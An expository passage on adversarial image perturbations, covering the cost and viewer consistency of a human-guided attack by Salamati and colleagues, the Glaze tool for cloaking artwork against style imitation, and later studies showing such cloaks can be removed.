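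To change individual pixels in one small picture, Salamati and colleagues typically ran 180 rounds, and in each the person picked two of four candidates. A shorter run took 100 rounds. When the attack only darkened the red, green and blue channels, three rounds were enough, with five picks from up to 20 candidates in each, because the search had to find only three numbers instead of one for every pixel.

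Salamati and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on the viewer. Twenty people each saw ten source pictures with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest. By the published measure of spread, two participants' picks typically differed on about 0.8 of the five, while a participant's picks differed from the L1 norm's on about 1.2. People were therefore fairly consistent, but on these pictures the L1 norm matched them on nearly four picks out of five. Salamati and colleagues thought the human-guided images looked better than those guided by L1, especially after colour changes, but they did not have independent viewers compare the results.

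Picking the closest images also sets no absolute limit on how visible the change can be. Even if all four candidates look obviously damaged, the person has to pick two. The finished image would need a separate detection test before anyone could call the change imperceptible.

The number of judgements is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. At ten seconds per judgement, 180 rounds take half an hour, and attacking 10,000 test pictures would take 5,000 hours. Adversarial training would be infeasible because it needs new attacked pictures throughout. Larger pictures also make the search harder. The matrix that describes the distribution's shape has about a million entries for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, but it would have nearly 23 billion for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture.

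### Cloaking artwork against imitation

Artists may also want to disrupt a model without spoiling their pictures. Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023, alters an artwork before the artist posts it. The altered picture should look almost the same to people, but its features should resemble those of a picture in another style. An image generator that trains on it then learns the wrong style. Glaze limits the change with LPIPS, using a penalty that, like LPA's, is zero up to the limit and rises beyond it.

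Glaze's developers surveyed more than 1,000 artists about the tool and the changes it makes. At an LPIPS limit of 0.05, Glaze disrupted more than 92% of attempts at imitation, as measured by both artists' ratings and a CLIP-based score, and more than 85% when the imitator used countermeasures the developers had anticipated. The developers warn that the changes are easier to see in art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so the same LPIPS limit doesn't hide them equally well in every style.

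The protection has not lasted. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Simple processing before training, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an off-the-shelf model, greatly weakened the protection, and people who compared the resulting imitations confirmed this. In *LightShed* (2025), Hanna Foerster and colleagues trained a network to detect and remove protective perturbations.

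An artist can't update a cloak on copies people have already downloaded, while an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it. A looser LPIPS limit would allow a stronger cloak but leave more visible damage on the artwork.
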